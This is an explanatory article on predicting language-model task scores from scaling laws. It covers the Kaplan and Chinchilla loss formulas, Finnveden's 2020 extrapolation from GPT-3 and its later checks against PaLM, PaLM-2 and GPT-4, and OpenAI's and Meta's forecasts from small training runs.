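# Predicting how future GPT-style models will perform on tasks as they are scaled up

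## What is predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT series, build each generation with more computation and data than the one before, and they want to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. A model's average error at predicting text is fairly easy to forecast, because it falls along a smooth curve as computation grows, and researchers have successfully extrapolated that curve since 2020. Scores on the tasks people care about, such as answering exam questions, writing code or doing mathematics, are harder to forecast. The average score over many tasks usually rises with scale, but the score on a single task may rise early, late or not at all.

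"GPT-N" is shorthand for a GPT model that does not exist yet or, more broadly, any later and larger language model of the same kind. Forecasters predict GPT-N's test score from quantities the developer chooses in advance (model size, amount of text, and amount of computation).

### Loss, perplexity and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers stored inside it) so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text.

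Researchers score a model's next-token predictions with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so here it is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss on real text, because the next token can't always be known. That remaining loss is the floor, and the part of a model's loss above it is the reducible loss.

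A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text it was measured on and how that text was split into tokens. Loss per token is higher when the vocabulary has longer tokens, because each one is harder to predict, and lower on computer code than on prose, because code is more predictable.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For pretraining, a rule of thumb is compute ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six by counting operations per parameter for each token. Running the network forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four. By this rule, training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion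 tokens took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The model and the product

A downstream task is any test other than predicting the next token of the training text. A pretrained model can attempt many downstream tasks with no further training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) did this by few-shot prompting. They put solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, followed by one unsolved case, and let the model continue the text. The setting is called one-shot when there is a single example and zero-shot when there are none.

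How a task is presented can change a model's score a good deal. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the same GPT-3 network with the same loss got 76.2% right zero-shot and 86.4% when the passages were rewritten as fill-in-the-blank exercises with solved examples in front.

The models people use in products have also gone through post-training, in which developers fine-tune them on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some goal. In a November 2026 post about its pretraining losses, OpenAI described pretraining as the stage that creates the capabilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw them out. The company called this picture simplified. It also noted that letting a model reason step by step drastically raises its capabilities without improving its perplexity, which does not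 fit this picture well. A published score for a current product therefore reflects both pretraining and whatever its developers did afterwards.

Raw scores on different tests do not compare well either, since guessing alone earns 25% on a four-option test and nothing on a test with open answers. Normalised accuracy corrects for this. It rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and the best achievable result gives 1:

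normalised accuracy = (score − guessing score) / (best score − guessing score)

A model that scores 70% on a four-option test has a normalised accuracy of 0.60 if a perfect score is possible, or 0.64 if faulty questions cap the achievable score at 95%. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) use the formula with a best score of 1. They also offer a variant with a lower ceiling, because popular tests contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions.

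### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss (or sometimes a task score) as a function of parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models. They trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found power laws, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Their formulas let the loss fall toward zero, though they noted that the trend must flatten before it gets there. They also advised using extra compute mostly for larger models and only a little for more text. GPT-3 was trained in line with that advice, on about 1.7 tokens per parameter by the count in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

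Two years later a group at the laboratory DeepMind came to a different view. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor. The next term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the last is the penalty for limited training. With the constants they printed, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives as the standard values, it becomes

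loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and N^0.34 is about 6,650, which makes the size penalty 0.06. D is 300 billion and D^0.28 is about 1,635, which makes the data penalty 0.25. The two penalties add up to a reducible loss of about 0.31, and adding the irreducible loss gives a total of 2.00. These losses are calculated, not measured. GPT-3 is ten times larger than the largest models in the fit and was trained on different text, so 0.31 is best read as GPT-3's position on DeepMind's scale.

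GPT-3 was also badly balanced, with four fifths of its reducible loss coming from too little text. If its makers had used the same compute to train about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their own large model), the formula would give a reducible loss of 0.27. Compute is "well-spent" when the developer divides it between parameters and tokens so as to get the lowest loss.

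For a fixed amount of compute, ND is fixed, and the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that split, a slightly larger network and slightly more text would help equally. If compute is always split this way, both penalties shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that power is −0.154, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, a cut of about 30%. Starting from a reducible loss of 0.31, three successive tenfold increases lower it to 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage, from 2.00 to 1.91, 1.84 and 1.80.

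Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a reducible loss of 0.30 for Gopher and 0.25 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did predict text better, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, which was 7.6 points above Gopher. The researchers acknowledged that this was a single comparison at large scale, but the results matched their prediction on both loss and downstream tasks.

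Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the two groups' disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they had to be. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the disagreement to how parameters were counted, since Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and Hoffmann and colleagues included them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting on models of 4 to 268 million parameters and got a reasonable law from each. The fit depended on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. They found no visible law when they tried 4 settings per model size, but an accurate one when they tried 256.

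Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the 2022 constants by reading 240 data points off a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitting the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added further error. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows what each set of constants implies.

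| Constants | Floor | GPT-3, reducible loss | GPT-3, total loss | Cut in reducible loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 0.31 | 2.00 | 30% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.28 | 1.98 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.19 | 2.01 | 34% |

All three agree on the total loss to within 0.03. They disagree a lot about how much of it is reducible, because the floor is also an estimate, and any error in it changes the reducible part by the same amount. This hardly matters for forecasting the total loss of a model somewhat larger than today's, but it matters more to anyone who uses the reducible loss to measure how much a model can still improve. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of its own loss figures.

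### From loss to task scores

Even if the forecast is right and GPT-N has a total loss of 1.91, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3, we can't work out from those two numbers how many exam questions GPT-N will get right. The loss is an average over every token in a large sample of text, most of which has no bearing on any given exam. As Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, two models can have the same average loss but make different errors, and individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse while the average loss keeps falling.

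A model's loss can be only loosely related to its performance on tasks. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 models ranked by loss on ordinary web text with how they ranked by scores on six hard reasoning tests. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the models came from six families and had various kinds of post-training, which is close to the hardest case for loss as a predictor. The relation is much tighter within a series of models that share their data and training methods.

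The usual way across the gap is two-step prediction. A forecaster first predicts the loss from parameters and data (or compute), and then predicts the task score from the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the DeepMind form for the first step and an S-shaped curve for the second:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0))) + b

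Here L is the loss, L0 is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets the steepness, and a and b together set the top and the bottom. For L, they preferred the loss on the text of the correct answers to the loss on general text. The curve is S-shaped because weak models, which have a high loss, can only guess. As the loss falls, the score rises and then levels off, since it cannot exceed 100%.

A forecaster can predict a model's loss exactly and still miss its test score by more than 20 points, because small models give little information about where the score starts to rise steeply. In an invented example, normalised accuracy follows an S-curve with a midpoint at a reducible loss of 0.22 and a steepness of 20. At GPT-3's loss of 0.31 the score is 14%, and the next three tenfold increases in efficiently used compute raise it to 50%, 79% and 90%. If the midpoint is at 0.17 instead, the score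 at GPT-3's loss is 6%, which can be hard to tell from 14% on a short, noisy test. After one tenfold increase in compute, the score is 27% rather than 50%.

### Four assumptions

Two-step prediction works if the loss trend continues, the link from loss to score is stable, the test measures the same thing at every scale, and developers train later models the same way as earlier ones.

The loss trend has the best track record. Brown and colleagues extended the 2020 trend to a hundred times more compute and saw at most a slight departure from it. No theory guarantees that it will hold for another factor of a hundred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Hoffmann and colleagues already saw some curvature at the upper end of their data.

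The link from loss to score is less reliable. Bhagia and colleagues found that, for a given task, small models of different sizes fall on one shared S-curve, as the method requires. Hu and colleagues tested such curves more severely, on 66 tasks. Even with the true loss at the later point supplied, which removed any error from the first step, the curves missed by 3.56 percentage points on average. The error was about four times as large on model families with other data and architectures as on reruns of familiar models. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the fitted S-curve also depends on the starting values and settings of the fitting program. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published data to look for a simpler link, a straight line after a suitable transformation, and found a close fit in only 39% of cases.

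The same test can pose different problems for small and large models. The fill-in-the-blank format that raised GPT-3's LAMBADA score by 10 points lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. Bhagia and colleagues describe a similar effect with multiple-choice questions. Even small models show steady progress when scored on the probabilities they give to the full text of each answer. But models need several billion parameters before they can name the letter of the right answer, so a curve fitted below that size would reflect only guessing. Test questions that leak into the training text can also distort the curve, because larger models can memorise more. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of it in. They judged the effect on most of their results to be minimal.

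Of the four assumptions, sameness of training is the one that developers break deliberately. They change the training data, which affects how loss relates to task performance. Krajewski and colleagues trained one set of models only on general web text, and as these models grew, they improved on general questions but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Lourie and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, hold that models with equal loss have equal abilities even if they differ in size, architecture or tokeniser, provided that the pretraining data stays fixed. Developers also train small models on far more text than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run, and then compute alone no longer determines the loss. Post-training, especially reinforcement learning, changes the scores further.

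Some forecasters fit the task score directly to compute, without predicting the loss first. Krajewski and colleagues did this for twelve tests and made smaller errors than with the two-step method, because errors in the predicted loss no longer carried over into the predicted score. A direct fit still depends on the trend staying steady, the test measuring the same thing throughout, and the training not changing.

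### The kinds of evidence

Lukas Finnveden's 2020 extrapolation from the eight sizes of GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues tested is the longest-running trial of the idea. It can now be compared with results from later models, though these models are few and their developers trained them differently. Small training runs allow much better control, because a developer can hold the data and methods fixed and check both steps of the prediction separately. These checks usually use fairly easy tests and cover a limited range of scale.

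Studies of single tasks show how often scores fail to follow a smooth S-curve. In cases of emergence, for example, a score stays near chance over a range of scales and then rises quickly. Theories about what makes up a fall in loss may explain which tasks follow the curve, and are most useful when they identify in advance the tasks that will not.

Comparisons across published models cover many developers and a wide range of compute, but they mix the effect of scale with every other difference between the models. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 come from the largest existing models, but each company measures loss on its own text. Results on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning bear on how much of a test score pretraining loss can explain. Dated forecasts of test scores are the clearest evidence, because forecasters recorded them before anyone knew the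 results and cannot explain away errors by refitting the curve.

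## The 2020 extrapolation from GPT-3 and its later checks

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3's design at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported all eight models' scores on every test. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden drew curves through those scores and extended them to models that would cost a billion dollars or more to train. Two follow-up posts in 2022 and 2023 added newer models to the same graphs.

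### Choosing the axes

Finnveden used the few-shot scores and grouped the tests into eleven categories. Eight were translation, question answering, common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, text completion, pronoun puzzles, SAT analogies and SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests. The other three were arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI, in which a model judges whether a statement fits a short passage. To create ANLI, people wrote questions that fooled a language model, a new model was trained on those questions, and the process was repeated over three rounds.

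The graph's vertical axis shows normalised accuracy. Nobody knew the best achievable scores, so Finnveden set them about 5% above human performance where a human figure existed. Translation had no good human figure, so Finnveden guessed a maximum of 55 on the usual scale, BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

The average weights every category equally, whereas Brown and colleagues averaged over 42 individual tests. Their curve turns sharply upward at the largest model, and much of that upturn comes from arithmetic, which has ten tests while the typical category has four or five. Weighting categories equally removes most of the upturn. It also gives a single set of 374 analogy questions as much weight as all of SuperGLUE, which Finnveden thought hardly ideal.

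A trend drawn against model size would rise too slowly, because all eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. By the scaling laws of the time, that was far more text than was efficient for the small models and barely enough for GPT-3, so the small models were unusually good for their size. The imbalance looks worse under Hoffmann and colleagues' later ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, by which 300 billion tokens would suit a model of about 15 billion parameters.

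Finnveden put the loss on the horizontal axis instead. This works if two models with the same loss do about equally well on tasks, whether they reached it through more parameters or more text. It doesn't require all tasks to improve at the same rate. The axis is logarithmic because loss follows a power law, so equal distances along it represent equal multiples of compute.

### Which scores moved together

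Scores in most categories started and ended at similar levels and rose in roughly straight lines at similar rates. Finnveden found this surprising for such different tasks, but partly attributed it to researchers picking tests that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models. Arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI behaved differently. The table gives the few-shot scores, in percent, that Brown and colleagues reported for five individual tests.

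| Parameters | WinoGrande (pronouns) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Two-digit addition | Removing inserted symbols from a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 51.3 | 25.5 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 350 million | 52.6 | 28.4 | 18.7 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 760 million | 57.5 | 32.3 | 24.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 59.1 | 36.7 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.6 | 39.5 | 29.7 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
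| 6.7 billion | 67.4 | 43.7 | 29.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 70.0 | 44.8 | 32.3 | 55.5 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 77.7 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 | 67.2 |

A forecast based only on the first six models would have predicted GPT-3's WinoGrande score fairly well but missed its addition score completely. On the hardest round of ANLI, every model smaller than GPT-3 stayed near the 33% expected from guessing, while GPT-3 reached about 40%. In the word-scrambling tests, GPT-3 restored two thirds of the words with symbols inserted but less than 1% of reversed words.

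Some of the jump in the table's last row is due to a larger increase in model size. GPT-3 is more than thirteen times the size of its predecessor, while each of the earlier models is two or three times the size of the one before. However, the addition score had already risen from 12% to 56% when model size only doubled.

Finnveden attributed the jumps to the narrowness of the tasks. Once a model learns a method for addition, it can apply it every time. A rival explanation is that the tokeniser splits numbers and words into awkward pieces. If the tasks that matter most in future are equally narrow, further scaling could bring surprises. But Finnveden expected most of the value to come from doing well across a wide range of tasks. Average performance across tasks had improved steadily, which made a sudden leap from scale alone look less likely.

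### Straight line or sigmoid

Finnveden expected each score to follow an S-curve, but the GPT-3 data were too noisy and stopped too early to show where the curves would bend. So the post shows two simple fits, a straight line and a sigmoid (an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100% and is steepest at 50%). The straight-line graph leaves out arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI, whose scores clearly did not follow straight lines, but the average still includes them. The sigmoid graph leaves out only ANLI.

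Suppose normalised accuracy rises from 50% to 65% when compute increases tenfold. A straight line adds 15 points for each further tenfold increase. A sigmoid multiplies the odds (the ratio of right to wrong) by a constant. The odds are 1 at 50% and 65/35, or 1.857, at 65%, so the constant is 1.857. The next tenfold increase raises the odds to 3.45, an accuracy of 77.5%, and the one after that raises them to 6.41, or 86.5%.

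| Compute, relative to the first measurement | Straight line | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 100 | 80% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | impossible (110%) | 92.2% |
| 100,000 | impossible | 95.7% |

The line and the sigmoid are hard to tell apart at first. After one more step they differ by 2.5 points, which is within the noise of many tests. But they give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a high score. Starting from 65%, the line reaches 95% with 100 times more compute, while the sigmoid needs nearly 6,000 times more.

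Finnveden preferred the sigmoids as a median guess, but thought they were somewhat more likely to be too low than too high, because the measured curves still looked straight and might stay straight up to 80 or 90%. Finnveden called this judgement speculation that could go either way. Researchers have since disputed whether a sigmoid is the right shape.

### From loss to compute and cost

The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues turn a loss into an amount of compute, but they include two formulas that eventually conflict. One gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute when text is unlimited. The other gives the loss that a model with N parameters reaches if it trains on D tokens until it stops improving:

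loss = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the exponents α_N and α_D are about 0.076 and 0.103. A model must process each token at least once, which takes 6ND operations. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the compute formula predicts losses so low that a single pass through the text needed to reach them would exceed the compute budget. The best available explanation was that larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer passes, but the number of passes can't fall below one. Finnveden therefore used the formula above and assumed a single pass for very large models.

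For a fixed amount of compute, this loss is lowest when D grows in proportion to N^0.74, so compute grows as N^1.74. A tenfold increase in compute then allows a model 3.8 times larger and cuts the loss by a little under 10%. These estimates are very uncertain. GPT-3 used about six times the compute that this formula gives for its loss, and another set of constants from Kaplan and colleagues raises the estimates for future models by a factor of two to five.

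For money, Finnveden assumed that a dollar buys 2.4 × 10^17 operations. At that price GPT-3's training compute comes to about $1.3 million, and a billion dollars buys about 760 times as much. The post's main conclusions on cost were these:

- Near-perfect scores looked at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute away, or about $1 billion. A hundredfold increase would probably not be enough, and a ten-thousandfold increase might be.
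- With plain scaling of the same methods, the chance of getting there passed one half only after an increase of 100,000 to 1,000,000 times, at $100 billion to $1 trillion.
- Better software, set against bottlenecks such as a shortage of text, might lower that to $10–100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the next five to ten years might bring it down to $1–10 billion.

A billion dollars was close to DeepMind's yearly spending in 2020, and Google spent about $30 billion a year on research and development. A large company could therefore afford the discounted figure but not a trillion dollars.

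The supply of text could have limited scaling before money did. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over a trillion tokens. Finnveden considered other possible sources, including video, private email, and Google's scanned books, which held some 4 trillion words. He judged that developers could gather at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl held if they had the incentive, though lower-quality sources might make training up to ten times more expensive.

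The cost of running a larger model could also limit its use. At the time, OpenAI charged a cent for about 250 tokens of GPT-3's output. If the price rose in proportion to size, a model about 180 times larger would cost a cent per word. Freelance writers typically charge 3 to 30 cents per word, so a model that was still worse than a person would be too expensive for many small, menial jobs. Finnveden expected progress in hardware and algorithms to solve much of this problem.

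### What near-perfect scores would mean

None of the tests requires more than ordinary human ability, so no score on them could be direct evidence of superhuman performance. Finnveden also did not think high scores would show much about whether a model could plan over the long term, understand particular people deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. Finnveden's best guess was that a scaled-up model with near-perfect scores would still be much worse than people at many important tasks, unless some simple variation on it turned out to be very capable.

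Researchers had also often seen models solve a test by exploiting statistical quirks in its questions, so a model fine-tuned to human level on just one of these tests would not have impressed Finnveden. A single model that reached human level on almost all of them, from at most a hundred examples each, would have been much more impressive, because quirks are harder to learn from a few examples and its ability would probably carry over to other tasks.

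Finnveden was more confident about useful work, expecting that developers could quite easily adapt such a model to customer service, telemarketing, the scheduling and booking that personal assistants do, and research chores such as copy-editing, summarising papers and writing routine code. Adoption could take years, and Finnveden did not expect these uses to automate most economic activity. The argument has a gap because people disagree on many questions in these tests, and a model can match their scores without being reliable enough to run a business process.

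The post also connects the scores to a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, whose draft report estimated when AI might transform the economy. Her central model estimates how many parameters a network needs to match people at a task and how many training samples a network of that size needs. The compute needed for each sample depends on the task's "horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. The horizon for text prediction is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. The horizon for learning how to learn could be several days, some 100,000 times longer.

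Cotra assumes that the number of parameters needed is about the same for tasks with short and long horizons. If so, and if near-perfect scores mean human-level performance on one-token tasks, then the size at which the GPT-3 trends approach their maximum is also an estimate of the size needed for tasks with longer horizons. That size was close to Cotra's median estimate of around 10^15 parameters, which Finnveden took as some evidence that the median was roughly right.

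The extrapolation was weak evidence, for several reasons given in the post. The tests cover only a small part of what people do in short tasks, which would make the estimate too low. Researchers might find much better ways to reach human level than scaling up GPT-3, which would make it too high. Finnveden was also unsure whether horizon length was a coherent idea. Cotra's 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, so many extrapolations would have fallen within it.

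### PaLM and the change of scaling law

In April 2022 Google reported scores for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training it took about eight times as much compute as training GPT-3. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) fits the sigmoids only to the GPT-3 models, so PaLM's scores can test the forecast. Google had not published a comparable loss, so Finnveden inferred one from PaLM's size and data.

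PaLM's average performance matched the trend, but results varied by category. SuperGLUE was above its trend, and ANLI, where scores were barely above chance in 2020, improved greatly. Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend, while text completion, pronoun puzzles and question answering were below it.

Finnveden called the match on the average amusing but gave it little weight because the category weights are arbitrary. Two years of better training methods should also have lifted PaLM above a trend that reflects only scale, so matching the trend may mean that scale alone would have left it slightly below. An error in PaLM's inferred loss could have the opposite effect. GPT-3's loss was slightly worse than the scaling law predicts, and if PaLM's was too, the graph assumes too low a loss for PaLM and makes its scores look worse against the trend than they were. In any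 case, an eightfold increase in compute is less than one step in the invented example above, which is too small to distinguish a line from a sigmoid.

Hoffmann and colleagues had published their scaling law just before, and under it the two forecasts that had agreed in 2020 no longer agreed. Developers can reach a given loss with less compute under the new law, so any test score that depends on loss should arrive sooner. Cotra's method starts from a fixed number of parameters, and the new law requires far more text per parameter. In a discussion under the post, Finnveden reran a replica of her model with the new ratio, and the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300-fold). A reader had estimated by eye that results that used to need 10^27 FLOP would now need only 10^25. Finnveden replied that the estimate ignored the conflict between Kaplan and colleagues'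 two formulas, and that the old and new losses were not directly comparable.

### PaLM-2 and GPT-4

By May 2023, two more models were available to check. Finnveden later gathered the three posts into a series, also called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023), and pointed readers to the last post for the graphs with the most data.

These graphs use reducible loss under the Hoffmann law as their horizontal axis, which implies faster progress even before any new model is added. To place the GPT-3 models on this axis, Finnveden took each model's measured loss, calculated the smallest combination of parameters and text that would reach it under the Kaplan law, and put those two numbers into the Hoffmann formula. Using the true sizes and 300 billion tokens would have given the small models too low a loss, because they probably did not have the right training settings to benefit from so much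 text. The two methods differ by a factor of about 4 in equivalent compute for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3.

Finnveden learned little new from PaLM-2, Google's successor to PaLM. Its size and training data were known only from a leak to CNBC, which put its training compute between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its average performance was slightly above the trend at the low estimate and slightly below it at the high one. The pattern across categories was about the same as PaLM's. Google had published only one-shot scores, so the comparison used one-shot scores for the older models too.

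OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or compute. Finnveden used the research organisation Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 63 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed that OpenAI had used it as efficiently as the Hoffmann law allows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes few-shot scores for only four of the more than twenty tests in the earlier graphs. The table compares them with GPT-3's. The normalised figures treat a perfect score as the maximum, which differs slightly from the maximums Finnveden guessed.

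| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Normalised, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 79.3 | 95.3 | 72% to 94% | as expected |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 96.3 | 35% to 95% | above |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 87.5 | 55% to 75% | below |
| DROP | 36.5 | 80.9 | 37% to 81% | below |

The average of the four was right on trend. Finnveden had expected improved algorithms and fine-tuning to make GPT-4 better than its compute alone would suggest, and so read the result as perhaps slightly under trend. But fine-tuning should not have affected these scores, because OpenAI ran the tests on the model before post-training.

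The high ARC score is probably due in large part to a change in how researchers give the test. Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 one answer option at a time, measured the probability it assigned to each, and took the best as its choice. OpenAI showed GPT-4 all the options together and asked for a letter, as in a human exam. According to *In Case You Missed It* (2024), that change alone raises the ARC-Challenge accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, from 64% to 93%. Nobody has published GPT-4's score under the old format, but if the new format raised it by even half as much, the old-format score would have been little or no higher than the trend, and the four-test average would have been below the trend.

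GPT-4 got fewer solved examples than GPT-3, with five rather than up to 50 for WinoGrande and three rather than 20 for DROP. More examples usually help, so this may explain part of GPT-4's shortfall on those two tests.

Even without these complications, four tests this close to their maximum would be a weak check on Finnveden's extrapolation, because scores near the top of a sigmoid hardly change with compute. In the invented example, a tenfold error in compute changes the predicted score by 15 points in the middle of the curve but by less than 4 points above 92%. HellaSwag results would have looked "as expected" under many different forecasts. The four-test average is also on trend only because one large upward error cancels two downward ones. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, which it based on smaller models trained in the same way, are a much better controlled test.

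The 2020 cost forecast was less accurate than the curves. GPT-4 came close to perfect on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $83 million at Finnveden's 2020 price. The post had forecast that near-perfect scores would cost $1 billion or more. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the forecast was for the average of all eleven categories and GPT-4 was still some way from perfect on WinoGrande and DROP. But the Hoffmann law would lead one to expect an overestimate, since developers had learned to get more from the same compute.

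In discussion after the 2023 post, Finnveden estimated that reaching a 90% average would still take about one more tenfold increase in compute, and that 95% would take about three such increases. He based this on the graph that excludes PaLM-2 and GPT-4 but covers far more tests.

### The four tests today

These tests are no longer very informative about the largest models. By October 2026, ARC-Challenge was being used to test small models. For example, *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) used 256 of its questions to evaluate a method on Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. *In Case You Missed It* concludes that much of ARC-Challenge's apparent difficulty came from the way it used to be presented.

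HellaSwag has a different problem. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes grammatical errors and nonsensical text in its questions, and warns that a test loses its validity when a model can find the right ending without reading the preceding scene. Gains of a point or two near the maximum score may then reflect how well a model handles faulty questions. Finnveden wrote in 2022 that newer and harder tests, such as MMLU, would be more informative than these, because a nearly solved test can show little further improvement.

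## Small training runs used to predict larger ones

A developer planning a large model can first train several small ones with the same design, data and methods, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to the planned size. The small runs have to be cheap, so the curve must extend far beyond the sizes measured.

### OpenAI's and Meta's forecasts

OpenAI made two forecasts of this kind for GPT-4. The company could not afford to tune a run of that size by trial and error, so it built training methods meant to behave predictably at every scale, and the forecasts tested whether they did. For the loss, it used a power law with a floor:

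loss = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the floor, and b is negative. OpenAI fitted the constants to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

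The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found an approximate power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α C^(−k)

Both α and k are positive constants. A small model that solves every problem 10% of the time has a mean log pass rate of −2.30. If k is 0.1, a thousand times more compute halves this figure to −1.15, which is equivalent to solving every problem 32% of the time.

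The logarithm makes hard problems count heavily. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an average pass rate of 50%, but its mean log pass rate is the same as if it passed both 30% of the time. A problem that a model never solves would make the mean log pass rate infinite, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, which excluded the 15 hardest. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training.

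OpenAI fitted this prediction to models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its published graph shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group of problems. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI gave no error figures.

Because OpenAI registered these predictions in advance, it could not have adjusted the formula to fit the answer. But forecasts would be most useful for the 15 missing problems, since small models could not solve them and a large one might. The "small" models may also have been fairly large. By Epoch's estimate, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about a sixteenth of GPT-3's. OpenAI warned that some abilities remain hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for more abilities before future runs.

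Meta used two-step prediction for Llama 3 in 2024. As Bhagia and colleagues describe it, Meta first searched for the small model with the best balance of size and training data at each compute budget. It then fitted one curve to predict the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge from compute, and an S-curve to predict accuracy from that loss. The search takes a good deal of extra compute, and the forecast covers only one test.

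### Over-trained models and average scores

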